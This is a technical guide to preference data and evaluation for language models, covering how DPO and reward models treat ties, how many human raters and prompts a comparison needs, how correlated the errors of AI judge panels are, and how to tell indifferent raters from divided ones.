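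When raters call two answers a tie, DPO preserves the ratio of their probabilities in the starting model, even if that ratio isn't 1. Suppose the starting model is a hundred times as likely to answer "red" as "green" when someone asks for a colour of the rainbow. If raters call the two a tie, the model will still be a hundred times as likely to answer "red" after DPO, so adding ties won't make its answers more varied.

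For a separate reward model, the loss on a tie instead makes the two scores equal, whatever probabilities the language model assigns to the outputs. Ties affect training from the first step, because a new reward model rarely gives two texts the same score. Reinforcement learning with equal scores then preserves the starting ratio between the two outputs' probabilities, as DPO does, provided the training reaches its ideal solution.

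Almost all experiments on ties so far have used DPO. Their results on how close the trained model stays to the starting model may not carry over to reward models. When a reward model is trained on ties, the ties constrain its scores, and a separate penalty keeps the language model close to the starting model.

### Margins from stronger and weaker preferences

A developer who has graded answers can set a larger margin for strong preferences, as Meta did for Llama 2. Without grades, the developer can ask which of two preferences is stronger. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose that an annotator look at two pairs, each with a known winner, and say which winner is further ahead. The margin of the weaker preference then becomes the minimum margin for the stronger one:

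loss = −log σ(d_strong − d_weak)

Training treats d_weak as a constant, because otherwise training could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. The researchers also limited d_weak to a fixed range to keep training stable.

The researchers tested the method on Llama-3.2-3B with UltraFeedback, using the AI-assigned scores to measure the strength of each preference. One version, which compared every preference with two weaker ones, predicted held-out preferences about 8 percentage points better than the nearest alternative. Another version compared random pairs of preferences, so strong preferences appeared more often as the stronger of the two. This version was less accurate but produced better text. When an AI annotator made the comparisons instead, the researchers tested only the random version, which improved the text but not the accuracy.

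Chittepu and colleagues found that improving accuracy on weak preferences can reduce accuracy on strong ones, and that the quality of the generated text can then suffer. A tie loss could have a similar effect if it improves accuracy on near-equal pairs but reduces it on clear ones, as in Chen and colleagues' figures. A developer should therefore judge the trained model by its outputs as well as by how well it predicts ties.

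Ties would provide these comparisons without extra labeling, because any decisive vote presumably reflects a stronger preference than a tie. The running example would yield 140 × 60, or 8,400, such comparisons, but they would add very little. When the tied pair's margin is near zero, the loss reduces to ordinary DPO for the other pair, and the method never adjusts the tied pair itself. A related method multiplies the ordinary loss by the strength of the preference, so it discards ties, which have a strength of zero.

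### Reward-model tests that include ties

Most tests of reward models count how often the model scores a correct or preferred answer above a worse one, so they can't detect arbitrary preferences between equally good answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) added 102 prompts that each have several correct answers. One prompt, which asks for a colour of the rainbow, has seven correct answers and any number of wrong ones.

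The score for this set combines two requirements. Every correct answer must score higher than every incorrect one, and the gap between the correct and incorrect answers must be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest correct ones. For example, if a reward model gives the correct answers "red" and "green" 5.0 and 3.9 and the incorrect answer "brown" 3.5, it meets the first requirement but fails the second, because red is 1.1 points above green and green is only 0.4 above brown. A language model trained on these scores would learn to favor red over green more strongly than green over the incorrect answer.

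A high overall score on the benchmark doesn't guarantee a good score on ties. When the benchmark came out, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average over all subjects, but it scored 81.2 on ties, well below the best score of 90.6. Among the AI judges, Claude Opus 4 scored 83.7 on ties and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67.2. Newer models may do much better.

Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models, all with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on chosen and rejected responses. Their results are a good argument against the view that a reward model needs tied pairs to treat equal answers equally:

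| Starting model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT | 56.1 | 57.5 | 60.6 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 69.1 | 71.1 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 62.4 | 56.0 | 87.6 |
| Llama 70B Instruct | Not reported | Not reported | 88.3 |

Changing the starting model and using a broader mix of data raised the score by up to 30 points without a tie loss. The scores for each combination come from the reward model with the best overall result, so some of the differences may be due to luck. Nobody appears to have trained the same models with and without ties and compared them on this set. That comparison would show whether training on ties helps when the starting model is already strong.

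The prompts cover only ties between correct answers, such as "red" and "green", where no rater has to weigh tone against completeness. A reward model could do well on these prompts and still score one essay much higher than another that readers like equally.

Scores on the set also correlate less than scores on most of the benchmark with how well a reward model picks the best of several responses. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the tasks they used for comparison, none of which directly required the skill the set tests. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a later study of AI judges that score answers with written criteria, left the ties out because they didn't fit its test format.

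### Whether keeping ties beats discarding them

No published experiment seems to show that training on ties gives better results than discarding them for models as large as a leading lab's. Liu and colleagues, Chen and colleagues and *TODO* used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and their ties came from AI judges or automatic scores. Only Chen and colleagues clearly compared tie losses with discarding ties. They found similar quality, with some evidence that the tie losses changed the model less.

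Developers have trained on ties recorded by people, starting with Christiano and colleagues in 2017. More recently, *Reward Lightning* (2026) used the Rao–Kupper loss with a θ of 5 to train a reward model for generated video on human choices. According to the paper, ordinary Bradley–Terry models often give tied videos sizeable margins, while the tie loss keeps those margins near zero. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in translation. This result shows that the method works with human ties, but better margins are not yet evidence of better videos.

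The Prompt-to-Leaderboard models were trained on far more human votes, including ties. But they are used to predict votes and choose between existing AI models, so they don't show whether training on ties makes a language model write better.

There is also reason to expect a drawback to discarding ties. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) analysed datasets that pair the best of several responses with the worst or with a random one. Choosing from more responses gives clearer preferences, which helps when labels are scarce. But responses of middling quality then appear in fewer comparisons, so the reward model learns less about how they rank. When labels are plentiful, this can outweigh the benefit of clearer preferences. The analysis assumes that no two responses are equally good, so it applies to near-ties rather than exact ones.

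Soft labels are a sensible first choice for a developer with human-labelled ties. They need no tie parameter, and the Davidson results suggest they would perform almost as well as a full tie model. A developer who prefers the Rao–Kupper loss should estimate the threshold from the data. The running example gives an α of 0.63, much lower than the 1.10 that Chen and colleagues assumed. "Can't judge" answers don't belong in either loss.

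The developer should also keep some ties out of training and check the margins the finished reward model gives them. If a model trained only on decisive votes already gives them small margins, training on ties would correct little. If the margins are large, the developer can train one language model without the ties and another with soft labels for them, tune β separately for each, and have raters compare the outputs.

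## Deciding how many raters and how many prompts

To compare two trained models, a developer has to decide how many prompts to use and how many people to ask. With a budget of 600 judgments, the developer might have three raters judge 200 prompts each, since three people are easy to recruit and train. The 600 judgments would then reflect only three people's tastes. If one of the three dislikes long answers, a third of the judgments will lean against the wordier model.

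### Why 600 judgments can be worth 55

Score each judgment as 1 if A wins, 0 if it is a tie and −1 if B wins. The average score is then A's lead, which is 0.14, or 14 percentage points, in the running example. If K raters all judge the same N prompts, the variance of the average has three parts:

Var = σ²(prompt)/N + σ²(rater)/K + σ²(rest)/(NK)

Here σ²(prompt) measures how much A's lead varies between prompts, and σ²(rater) measures how much it varies between raters. σ²(rest) covers all other variation, including one rater's fondness for a particular answer and lapses of attention.

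Adding prompts shrinks the first and third parts of the variance but not the second, which doesn't depend on N. With three raters, the variance can't fall below σ²(rater)/3, however many prompts they judge.

The rater part is easy to overlook because it can be tiny for a single judgment. Suppose it makes up 5 percent of the variance of one score, so that two votes by the same rater on different prompts have a correlation of 0.05. Leaving aside the prompt part, the number of independent judgments that would give the same precision is

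effective judgments = NK / (1 + (N − 1) × 0.05)

Survey statisticians call the denominator the design effect. For three raters and 200 prompts it is 10.95, so the 600 judgments are equivalent to about 55 effective judgments (600 / 10.95). Each rater can contribute at most 1/0.05, or 20, effective judgments, so three raters can supply at most 60, however many prompts they judge.

In the running example, a correlation of 0.05 means individual raters' long-run leads for A have a standard deviation of about 18 points around the average of 14. If those leads follow a normal curve, about 22 percent of raters would favour B across many prompts, and about one in eight panels of three would have a majority of raters who favour B.

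The same 600 judgments are worth far more when more people share them. This table assumes that every judgment is on a different prompt:

| Raters | Judgments each | Effective judgments | Margin of error for A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 55 | ±22 points |
| 10 | 60 | 152 | ±13 points |
| 20 | 30 | 245 | ±10 points |
| 60 | 10 | 414 | ±8 points |
| 600 | 1 | 600 | ±7 points |

The margin for three raters is optimistic because it treats the correlation as known, and three people give very little evidence of how much raters vary.

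The running example's 200 judgments have the same problem. If 200 people gave one judgment each, A's lead is 2.4 times its standard error. If ten people gave twenty each, the 200 judgments carry about as much information as 103 independent ones, and the lead is only 1.7 times its standard error. The p-value rises from 0.02 to about 0.09.

This reasoning applies to claims about raters in general. If the three raters are the editors who decide what a company publishes, and the developer only wants to know which model those editors prefer, the rater term drops out of the formula and three raters are enough.

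Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured what happens when analysts ignore the rater part. They took 350 chatbot conversations that the same 123 people had all rated for safety, and resampled the ratings to simulate comparisons between two models, one of which they had made worse. With 5,000 ratings and accuracy as the measure, the p-value was 0.019 when they drew raters separately for each conversation, as if nobody had rated more than one, and 0.045 when they kept each rater's answers together.

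In a second dataset, the same raters had judged social media comments in batches of 20. Accounting for the batches raised the smallest sufficient budget from 500 ratings to 2,500. Both datasets contain safety or toxicity labels, so the effect may differ in size for preferences between two answers.

### One rater per prompt or several

Nothing obliges a developer to have every rater judge every prompt. Suppose 60 raters give ten judgments each, and that prompts account for 20 percent of the variance of a score and raters for 5 percent:

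| Design | Effective judgments |
|---|---|
| 600 prompts, one rater each | 414 |
| 200 prompts, three raters each | 324 |
| 60 prompts, ten raters each | 185 |

A rating on a new prompt improves the estimate of the overall lead more than another rating on an old prompt. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reached the same conclusion from real ratings. At a fixed budget, system rankings were consistently more stable when one person rated each document than when two people rated half as many documents. Running both models on an extra prompt also costs little compared with paying for a rater's time.

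Other research seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 raters per item. For every dataset they tried, 1,000 ratings or fewer could reliably separate two models on at least one measure, but this almost always took more than ten raters per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that even with 1,000 items, one measure needed at least 25 raters per item.

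The best split between raters and items depended on the measure. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) explain that more items help when a model only has to match the majority's answer, while more raters help when it has to match the full range of opinion.

In these simulations, models label items, for example as "toxic" or "not toxic", and are scored against human ratings of each item. Two or three ratings per item are a poor guide to how a population divides. In a pairwise comparison of two models, by contrast, the human votes are themselves the result, and errors on different prompts tend to cancel out. The advice to use more than ten raters per item therefore suits a developer who is building a test set for reward models or AI judges, especially if they should predict what share of people would prefer A. It doesn't apply to a developer who only wants to learn which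 model is ahead.

### What a majority vote adds

Several raters per prompt are also useful when each pair needs a trustworthy label of its own, as in training data. Suppose a question has a right answer, such as which summary of a lease gives the correct notice date, and raters make their errors independently. The chance that the majority is right is then:

| Each rater is right | Three raters | Five raters | Nine raters |
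|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 27% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 73% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 98% |

If each rater is right 60 percent of the time, a majority vote of three is only 5 percentage points more accurate than a single rater, and reaching 90 percent takes about 41 raters. Three raters who are each right 80 percent of the time do about as well. If clearer instructions or more reading time can raise accuracy from 60 to 80 percent, they are a much better use of resources than adding 38 raters. Voting makes the result worse on questions that most raters get wrong.

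With a tie option, three raters can give three different answers, leaving no majority. If A gets 42 percent of votes, ties get 30 percent and B gets 28 percent, this happens on 6 × 0.42 × 0.30 × 0.28, or about 21 percent, of items. A wins a majority on 38 percent of items, ties on 22 percent and B on 19 percent.

The developer needs a rule for the items without a majority, and should choose it before seeing the votes. The tie rate is 43 percent if these items are recorded as ties, 27 percent if they are discarded, and 28 percent if a fourth rater is asked. A fourth rater settles every case because the fourth answer must match one of the first three. The models and the raters' opinions are the same under all three rules, so the differences in tie rate come only from the choice of rule.

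Adding a fifth rater makes deadlocks more common. With the same shares, two answers get two votes each on 35 percent of items, compared with 22 percent for four raters. These figures assume that every prompt has the same shares. If half the prompts are hard and half are easy, as in the earlier split of the running example, three raters give three different answers on about 15 percent of items. When estimating the overall lead, the developer can avoid deadlocks by averaging the individual votes instead of taking a majority on each prompt.

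### Taking raters away from a panel of five

*DramaGrow* (Zhang and Su, 2026) shows how often a real panel would reach the same verdict with fewer members. Five people each compared AI-written scripts for short Chinese dramas and could mark a pair as hard to distinguish. Only one of an initial 96 pairs ended in a 2–2–1 split, so this panel agreed far more than five random draws from the running example would.

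On a further 135 pairs, the panel was unanimous on 81, split 4–1 on 33 and split 3–2 on 21. The researchers then recomputed the result for every possible panel of four and every possible panel of three:

| Vote of all five | Pairs | Panels of four | Panels of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 81 | All keep the verdict | All keep the verdict |
| 4–1 | 33 | All keep the verdict | All keep the verdict |
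| 3–2 | 21 | 40% keep it, 60% deadlock | 70% keep it, 30% reverse it |

The percentages in the last two columns are arithmetic and would be the same for any panel of five. For example, removing one person from the majority of a 3–2 vote always leaves a 2–2 tie. Only the numbers of pairs are empirical. Averaged over all 135 pairs, a random panel of three would reverse the five-person verdict about 5 percent of the time, and a single random rater would contradict it about 11 percent of the time.

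Those figures probably understate how much a new panel would differ, because everyone on the smaller panels helped reach the original verdict. Zhang and Su call a 4–1 vote the smallest stable margin, by which they mean that the verdict stays the same when someone leaves the panel. If a population is evenly divided, five randomly chosen members will still vote at least 4–1 one way or the other 37.5 percent of the time.

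The five raters also worked at very different speeds. On the first 96 pairs, the fastest took 237 minutes and the slowest took 866. Zhang and Su treat the five votes on each pair as correlated, not as separate samples, which is the right approach for a fixed panel.

### Trained panels and consumer panels

In food science, panel size depends on whether the study measures the food itself or consumers' responses to it. The Society of Sensory Professionals' *Recommendations for Publications Containing Sensory Data* (2018) reports that panels of trained tasters have had between 4 and 18 members. It recommends 100 or more people for consumer studies, though 300 to 600 or more may be necessary to support an advertising claim.

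Researchers use trained tasters as measuring instruments. They choose tasters for their ability, teach them to rate an attribute such as saltiness consistently, and check them regularly. They don't need to balance the panel by age or sex. Training reduces σ²(rater), so a handful of tasters can be enough.

Liking is different because variation between people is part of what the researcher wants to measure. A company can't find out how many customers like a salty soup by training eight people until they agree. The Society's guide rules out trained tasters for measuring liking. Consumer panels should represent the people who would buy the product and exclude the manufacturer's employees and anyone with special knowledge of it.

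The right number of consumers depends on how different the products are. Mammasse and Schlich (2014), in *Adequate number of consumers in a liking test*, ran seven trials in which 150 people scored five or six products. They then simulated 1,000 smaller panels of each size and checked how well these reproduced the original comparisons. An adequate panel needed only 20 people in one trial but 150 in another. Since 150 was the whole panel, that trial might have needed more.

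A presentation for the Society, *How many consumers are needed for hedonic measurement of overall liking*, suggests 40 people for an overall test of five products and 85 for three. Those numbers are for an analysis that tracks which scores came from the same person. It gives a minimum of 90 for comparing two particular products. It adds that the test needs enough people from every group the product is meant for, whatever the statistics require.

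AI developers often hire a few annotators and teach them detailed guidelines, as they would for a trained tasting panel, but then ask which answer they prefer, as they would ask a consumer panel. WebGPT's contractors, who followed a ranked list of criteria, were close to trained tasters. Arena's visitors are closer to consumers, though they are self-selected and may not resemble most users of AI.

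A small trained panel is suitable for judging which answer has fewer false statements or follows the guidelines better. Its votes are weak evidence about which answer users like. If the panel agrees on a matter of taste, that may show only that the guidelines were clear. A developer who wants to know whether users prefer a warmer tone should ask a hundred or more users, even if each judges only a few pairs.

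### Panels of AI judges

AI judges are cheap enough that a developer can easily add more of them. What each new judge contributes depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the others. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, researchers usually calculate

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

This has the same form as the earlier formula, but the correlation is now between different judges on the same item.

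Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families. On three sets of 1,000 items, with 100 human labels per item, the judges identified the logical relation between sentences or chose the more plausible of two explanations. On a fourth set, from RewardBench, they chose between two answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied preference pairs with small open-weight models and leading commercial ones. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for online shopping.

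| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, nine judges, sentences and explanations | 0.33 to 0.39 | 2.2 to 2.5 |
| Kohli, nine judges, RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five small models with two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, six leading and five small models | 0.19 | 3.8 |
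| *SynthAVE*, 21 combinations | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Adding judges soon stops helping, because the formula gives at most 1/ρ effective votes. With Kohli's correlation of 0.39, the limit is about 2.6, and five judges already supply 2.0. Unanimity is also weaker evidence when judges are not independent. On one of the three label sets, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9 percent of them, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would be wrong on about 0.02 percent.

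People also tend to err on the same items, but less often. Kohli estimates that ten people drawn at random from the human labels would supply 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compared the answers of 32 judges with the shares of people who gave each label. The judges' average was about as far from the human shares as the average of 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would be. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar judges raised this to the equivalent of at most 4.0 people.

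A panel with few effective votes can still be accurate. The three leading models in Hossain and colleagues' study had only 1.4 effective votes, but their majority was right on 93.3 percent of RewardBench pairs, compared with 91.5 percent for the mixed panel, which had 3.8 effective votes. On a safety dataset, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3 percent to 68.0. The evidence is divided on whether a panel beats its best member. *SynthAVE*'s panel did, while Kohli's best single judge beat the panel on RewardBench by 95.5 to 92.7 percent. Finding the best judge requires some trusted labels.

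Picking judges from different companies does not reliably produce different errors. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them, but Kohli's three most correlated pairs all came from different families. Hossain and colleagues found correlations of about 0.4 among leading models, whether or not they shared a provider, and only 0.07 between a leading model and a small one. Measuring the overlap directly is better. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two that made similar errors. This raised their measure of the panel's diversity by 25 to 56 percent and its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points.

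Shared errors can also make a comparison between two models look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues had ten judges vote on samples of 100 pairs. On one subject, a test that treated the 1,000 votes as independent was significant in 79 percent of samples, while a test that treated each pair as one observation was significant in 52 percent. The first test exaggerated the evidence, although its extra significant results weren't false alarms, because the better answers were known in advance. Treating each prompt as one observation is an easy way to avoid this exaggeration. On mathematics and one other subject, the choice of test almost never mattered.

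That fix doesn't remove a bias that a judge applies to every prompt, such as the preference for citations described earlier. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee Generalizable Results*, collected 684,000 AI evaluations of answers to medical questions. They compared how often answers advised patients to seek care when the question was written with and without attention to detail. Two judges' evaluations of the same answers showed significant differences in opposite directions. Both judges were small models, but the problem is the one in the first formula. A study with a single judge has a K of 1, and more prompts only make the estimate of that judge's preferences more precise.

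Running the same judge again doesn't add a rater. Repeated calls average out random variation between calls, but the judge's consistent leanings remain. The random variation can be large. In Zhang and Su's study, three identical calls to a judge that compared scripts directly gave the same answer on only 70 percent of pairs.

### A planning procedure

A developer can work through the plan in this order.

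1. **Decide what the panel is measuring.** For factual accuracy or compliance with guidelines, train a few raters and test them on pairs with known answers. For users' preferences, recruit from the people who will use the product.

2. **Choose the smallest lead that would change the decision.** For an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent level, the number of effective judgments is about 7.85 × variance / lead². With the running example's variance of 0.68 and a lead of 0.14, that is about 272.

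3. **Run a pilot to estimate how much raters differ.** Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, describes the general method, called generalizability theory: estimate the parts of the variance first, then use them to choose the numbers of items and raters. Suppose ten raters judge the same 30 prompts and their average scores have a variance of 0.051. If σ²(rest) is 0.51, then 0.51/30, or 0.017, of this is noise. That leaves 0.034 for σ²(rater), which is 5 percent of 0.68. An estimate from ten raters can easily be off by half, so it is safer to plan for a higher figure.

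4. **Choose the number of raters and the judgments from each.** With a correlation of 0.05 and a different prompt for each judgment, these designs all reach the target of 272:

| Judgments per rater | Raters | Total judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 273 | 273 |
| 10 | 40 | 400 |
| 20 | 27 | 540 |
| 50 | 19 | 950 |
| 200 | 15 | 3,000 |

No design with fewer than 14 raters can reach it. The cheapest choice depends on the cost of recruiting and training a rater relative to the cost of another judgment. If the correlation is really 0.10, a design with ten judgments per rater would require 52 raters instead of 40. The smallest panels also need a few extra raters because the analyst has to estimate the variation between raters from the panel itself.

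5. **Give most prompts to one rater and some to several.** The repeated prompts show how much raters disagree, which the developer needs in order to interpret ties. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests assigning more people to items that are likely to divide opinion, though its models tended to underestimate disagreement on the most divisive ones. Disagreement between AI judges can help to find them. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 AI models and three people classify political texts for 14 tasks, and the models disagreed most on the texts that also divided the people. When some prompts get extra votes, the analyst should average the votes within each prompt first, so that contested prompts don't count for more than others.

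6. **Check AI judges against people before adding more of them.** Have people label a few hundred pairs, and use these to measure each judge's accuracy and how often two judges make the same mistake. Start with the most accurate judge and add another only if the panel does better on pairs that played no part in choosing it. If the result is supposed to describe what users prefer, spend the remaining money on users.

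## Telling indifference from a divided panel

Suppose 100 raters compare the same two answers, A and B, with no tie option, and the votes split 50 to 50. The raters may be indifferent and picking at random, or half may firmly prefer A and the other half B. If they are indifferent, it hardly matters which answer users get, but if they are divided, either answer will disappoint half the users, and the developer may want the model to offer both or ask what the user wants.

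One vote per rater can't distinguish indifferent raters from an evenly divided panel, because a rater drawn at random from either population has a 50 percent chance of voting for A. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that anonymous two-way votes, in any number, identify the overall direction of preference but not the meaning of the disagreement. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) has a similar result for reward models. Without information about who cast each vote, no method that minimizes an average loss, as the usual ones do, can reliably find how much preferences vary between users, even with unlimited data.

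Having the same raters judge the pair again helps distinguish indifference from a divided panel. Raters who pick at random repeat their first answer half the time, while those with a firm preference nearly always repeat it.

### Asking the same people twice

In 1958 the statistician G. E. Ferris described a consumer research method in which an interviewer visits each consumer more than once with the same two products, A and B, and accepts "no preference" as an answer. His model divides consumers into three groups. One group always chooses A and another always chooses B. People in the third group have no preference, and on each visit they pick A with probability p, B with probability p, and otherwise answer "no preference".

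Suppose that all 200 judgments in the running example were about a single pair of answers, and that the 200 raters judge it again a week later. The totals are 84, 60 and 56 both times. The individual answers could still follow very different patterns:

| One rater's two answers | Everyone has the same chances | Half the raters have firm preferences |
|---|---|---|
| A both times | 35 | 68 |
| B both times | 16 | 40 |
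| A once, B once | 47 | 8 |
| One tie, one decisive vote | 84 | 48 |
| Tie both times | 18 | 36 |

In the middle column, every rater always has a 42 percent chance of picking A, a 30 percent chance of calling a tie and a 28 percent chance of picking B. The last column shows how Ferris's model recovers the three groups.

1. Only people without a preference ever switch or tie. They tie twice with probability (1 − 2p)² and switch between A and B with probability 2p².
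2. There are 36 double ties and 8 switches, a ratio of 4.5, which requires a p of 0.2.
3. With that p, people without a preference tie twice 36 percent of the time, so 36 double ties imply 100 such people.
4. By chance, 4 of these 100 pick A twice and 4 pick B twice. Subtracting them leaves 64 people who firmly prefer A and 36 who firmly prefer B.

Real counts won't fit exactly, so an analyst chooses the p and group sizes that make the observed counts most probable. The model also assumes that people with firm preferences always choose the response they prefer. Someone who prefers A but occasionally chooses B by mistake looks partly indifferent, so the method tends to understate how divided people are.

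Researchers disagree about how to treat people who change their answers between repeated tests. Baumgardner and Tatham drop them. Kim and Lee had 208 consumers test fermented milk twice and counted any answer that changed with the reference sample as no preference, which removed a bias that was apparent in the first test. Wilke, Cochrane and Chambers (2006), in *Multiple preference tests can provide more information on consumer preferences*, gave people the same pair four times. Many switched, although each of the four tests led to the same basic conclusion. Wilke and colleagues recommend keeping the inconsistent answers, because leaving them out distorts the pattern of preferences. Keeping them is the right choice for telling indifference from a divided panel, since the switches are the evidence of indifference.

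### Measuring how much people differ

With more than two judgments per person, an analyst can estimate how much people vary without sorting them into groups. The beta-binomial model does this for forced choice. Each person has their own chance of voting for A, and a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, describes how those chances vary. If each person votes n times and the average chance is μ, the number of votes for A per person has the variance

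nμ(1 − μ) × [1 + (n − 1)γ]

The first part is what the variance would be if everyone had the same chance. γ measures how much people differ, from 0 when they don't to 1 when each person always votes the same way. It is also the correlation between two votes by the same person.

This table shows 100 raters who each judge a pair four times, with half of all votes going to A:

| Votes for A out of four | Everyone tosses a coin (γ = 0) | Chances vary (γ = 0.5) | Two firm camps (γ = 1) |
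|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 27 | 50 |
| 1 | 25 | 16 | 0 |
| 2 | 38 | 14 | 0 |
| 3 | 25 | 16 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 27 | 50 |

The variances are 1, 2.5 and 4. To estimate γ, the analyst divides the observed variance by the coin-toss variance, subtracts 1 and divides the result by n − 1. A variance of 2.5 gives (2.5 − 1) / 3, or 0.5. When the votes split evenly overall, a γ above 1/3 means the beta curve is U-shaped, with more people near the extremes than in the middle.

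The beta-binomial model does not account for ties. Bojesen Christensen and colleagues therefore propose a version of the Thurstonian model in which each consumer has their own d′, drawn from a normal distribution, and all consumers share one threshold for answering "no preference".

In the companion document, Christensen and colleagues fit this model to repeated judgments of two yoghurts. With yoghurt A as the reference sample, the average d′ was 0.94 in A's favour. The standard deviation between consumers was 1.65, with an interval from 1.36 to 2.00, so the spread between consumers was larger than the average preference. If preferences are normally distributed across consumers, about 28 percent of consumers would favour B in the long run.

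The fitted probabilities varied widely between individuals. An average consumer would choose A 69 percent of the time and B 20 percent. A consumer at the 5th percentile would choose A 99 percent of the time, and one at the 95th percentile would choose B 86 percent of the time. The context mattered too, since A's average lead fell to 0.37 when B was the reference.

A large standard deviation doesn't prove there are two camps, because a normal curve has a single peak however wide it is. An analyst who suspects camps should also fit a model with two groups and check whether it describes the individual results better.

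### Too few ties as a sign of a split

Christensen and colleagues point out that an identicality norm can reveal a segmented population even if everyone votes only once. If identical items produce 30 percent ties, and two different items split the votes evenly with far fewer ties, people evidently perceived a difference and disagreed about which item was better.

A divided panel lowers the tie rate sharply only when the camps are far apart. With a threshold that gives 30 percent ties between identical items, two equal camps with a d′ of 2 in opposite directions would produce 44 percent for A, 12 percent ties and 44 percent for B, which is easy to spot. With a d′ of 1 in each direction, the tie rate would fall only to 24 percent. An 80 percent chance of detecting that drop would require about 760 judgments on identical pairs and another 760 on the real pair. In the running example, the tie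 rate was 30 percent for both kinds of pair, so there is no sign of a split, but a moderate one could easily be present.

Totals in AI comparisons cover many prompts, so they can be evenly split, with few ties, even when raters agree on every prompt. This could happen if model A is better at fixing code and model B is better at writing letters. Before concluding that people are divided, the developer has to confirm that raters disagree about the same pair of responses.

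### How firm raters' views of AI outputs are

Few AI datasets include repeated judgments. The 2026 paper *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* notes that 240,000 arena votes collected by January 2024 came from 90,000 users, on average fewer than three votes each.

One small test suggests that many preferences are not very firm. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. When they had first called a response only slightly better, they preferred it again in 17 of 29 cases, which is hard to distinguish from chance. The researchers then tested their models only on pairs with a strong preference.

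Suppose that, leaving aside "about the same" answers, raters who judge the same pair twice pick the same response 68 percent of the time. This could mean that every rater leans towards one response and picks it 80 percent of the time, or that 36 percent of raters always pick the same response and the rest choose at random. Even four judgments per rater would barely separate these explanations, because all four answers would match for 41 percent of raters in the first case and 44 percent in the second.

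Raters can be more consistent than this. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of responses on five-point scales and later rated some pairs again in reversed order. No rating changed by more than one point. Different annotators agreed less well, with correlations of 0.69 for ratings of form and 0.45 for meaning. People with stable but different standards would produce this pattern. However, the annotators weren't choosing the better response, and on a preference scale a one-point change can turn a slight preference into a tie.

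Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement by reading the texts. Apart from length, the common causes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 were:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
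| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Raters can disagree about a pair for several reasons, including an ambiguous prompt. For example, one prompt asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one reply the model describes itself as robust and scalable, and in the other it displays a command prompt. Both replies follow from reasonable readings of the request.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotation errors. This is plausible, but their evidence can't establish it, because nobody asked the raters for their reasons or had them judge the pairs again. Two answers can differ in length even if length isn't why the raters disagreed. The researchers who assigned causes to the disagreements also agreed with one another only moderately.

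Some pairs must also end up contested by chance. If 75 percent of people prefer A, four randomly chosen raters will still split two against two 21 percent of the time.

### Models with a term for each rater

A statistical model can use the raters' identities to separate habits from tastes. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply a Rasch model, a kind of model from educational testing, to ratings of hate speech. People and AI models rated social media comments on ten survey items, such as whether a comment is insulting or calls for violence. For each step up an item's response scale, the model has

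log odds of the higher answer = comment's score − item's difficulty − rater's severity − step's threshold

A rater with high severity needs a more hateful comment before giving a higher rating. The researchers fixed the comment scores and item difficulties at values estimated from human ratings and placed nine AI models on the same scale. All nine were less severe than the median person, so they flagged comments more readily.

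A single severity value per rater didn't fully explain the ratings. When Sachdeva and Boudol added a separate adjustment for each combination of AI model and survey item, 30 of the 90 adjustments were statistically significant. The AI models applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than their overall severity would predict, and were mostly less ready to say that a comment dehumanized people or called for violence. The study covered only hate speech, mostly in English, and used one answer from each AI model per comment.

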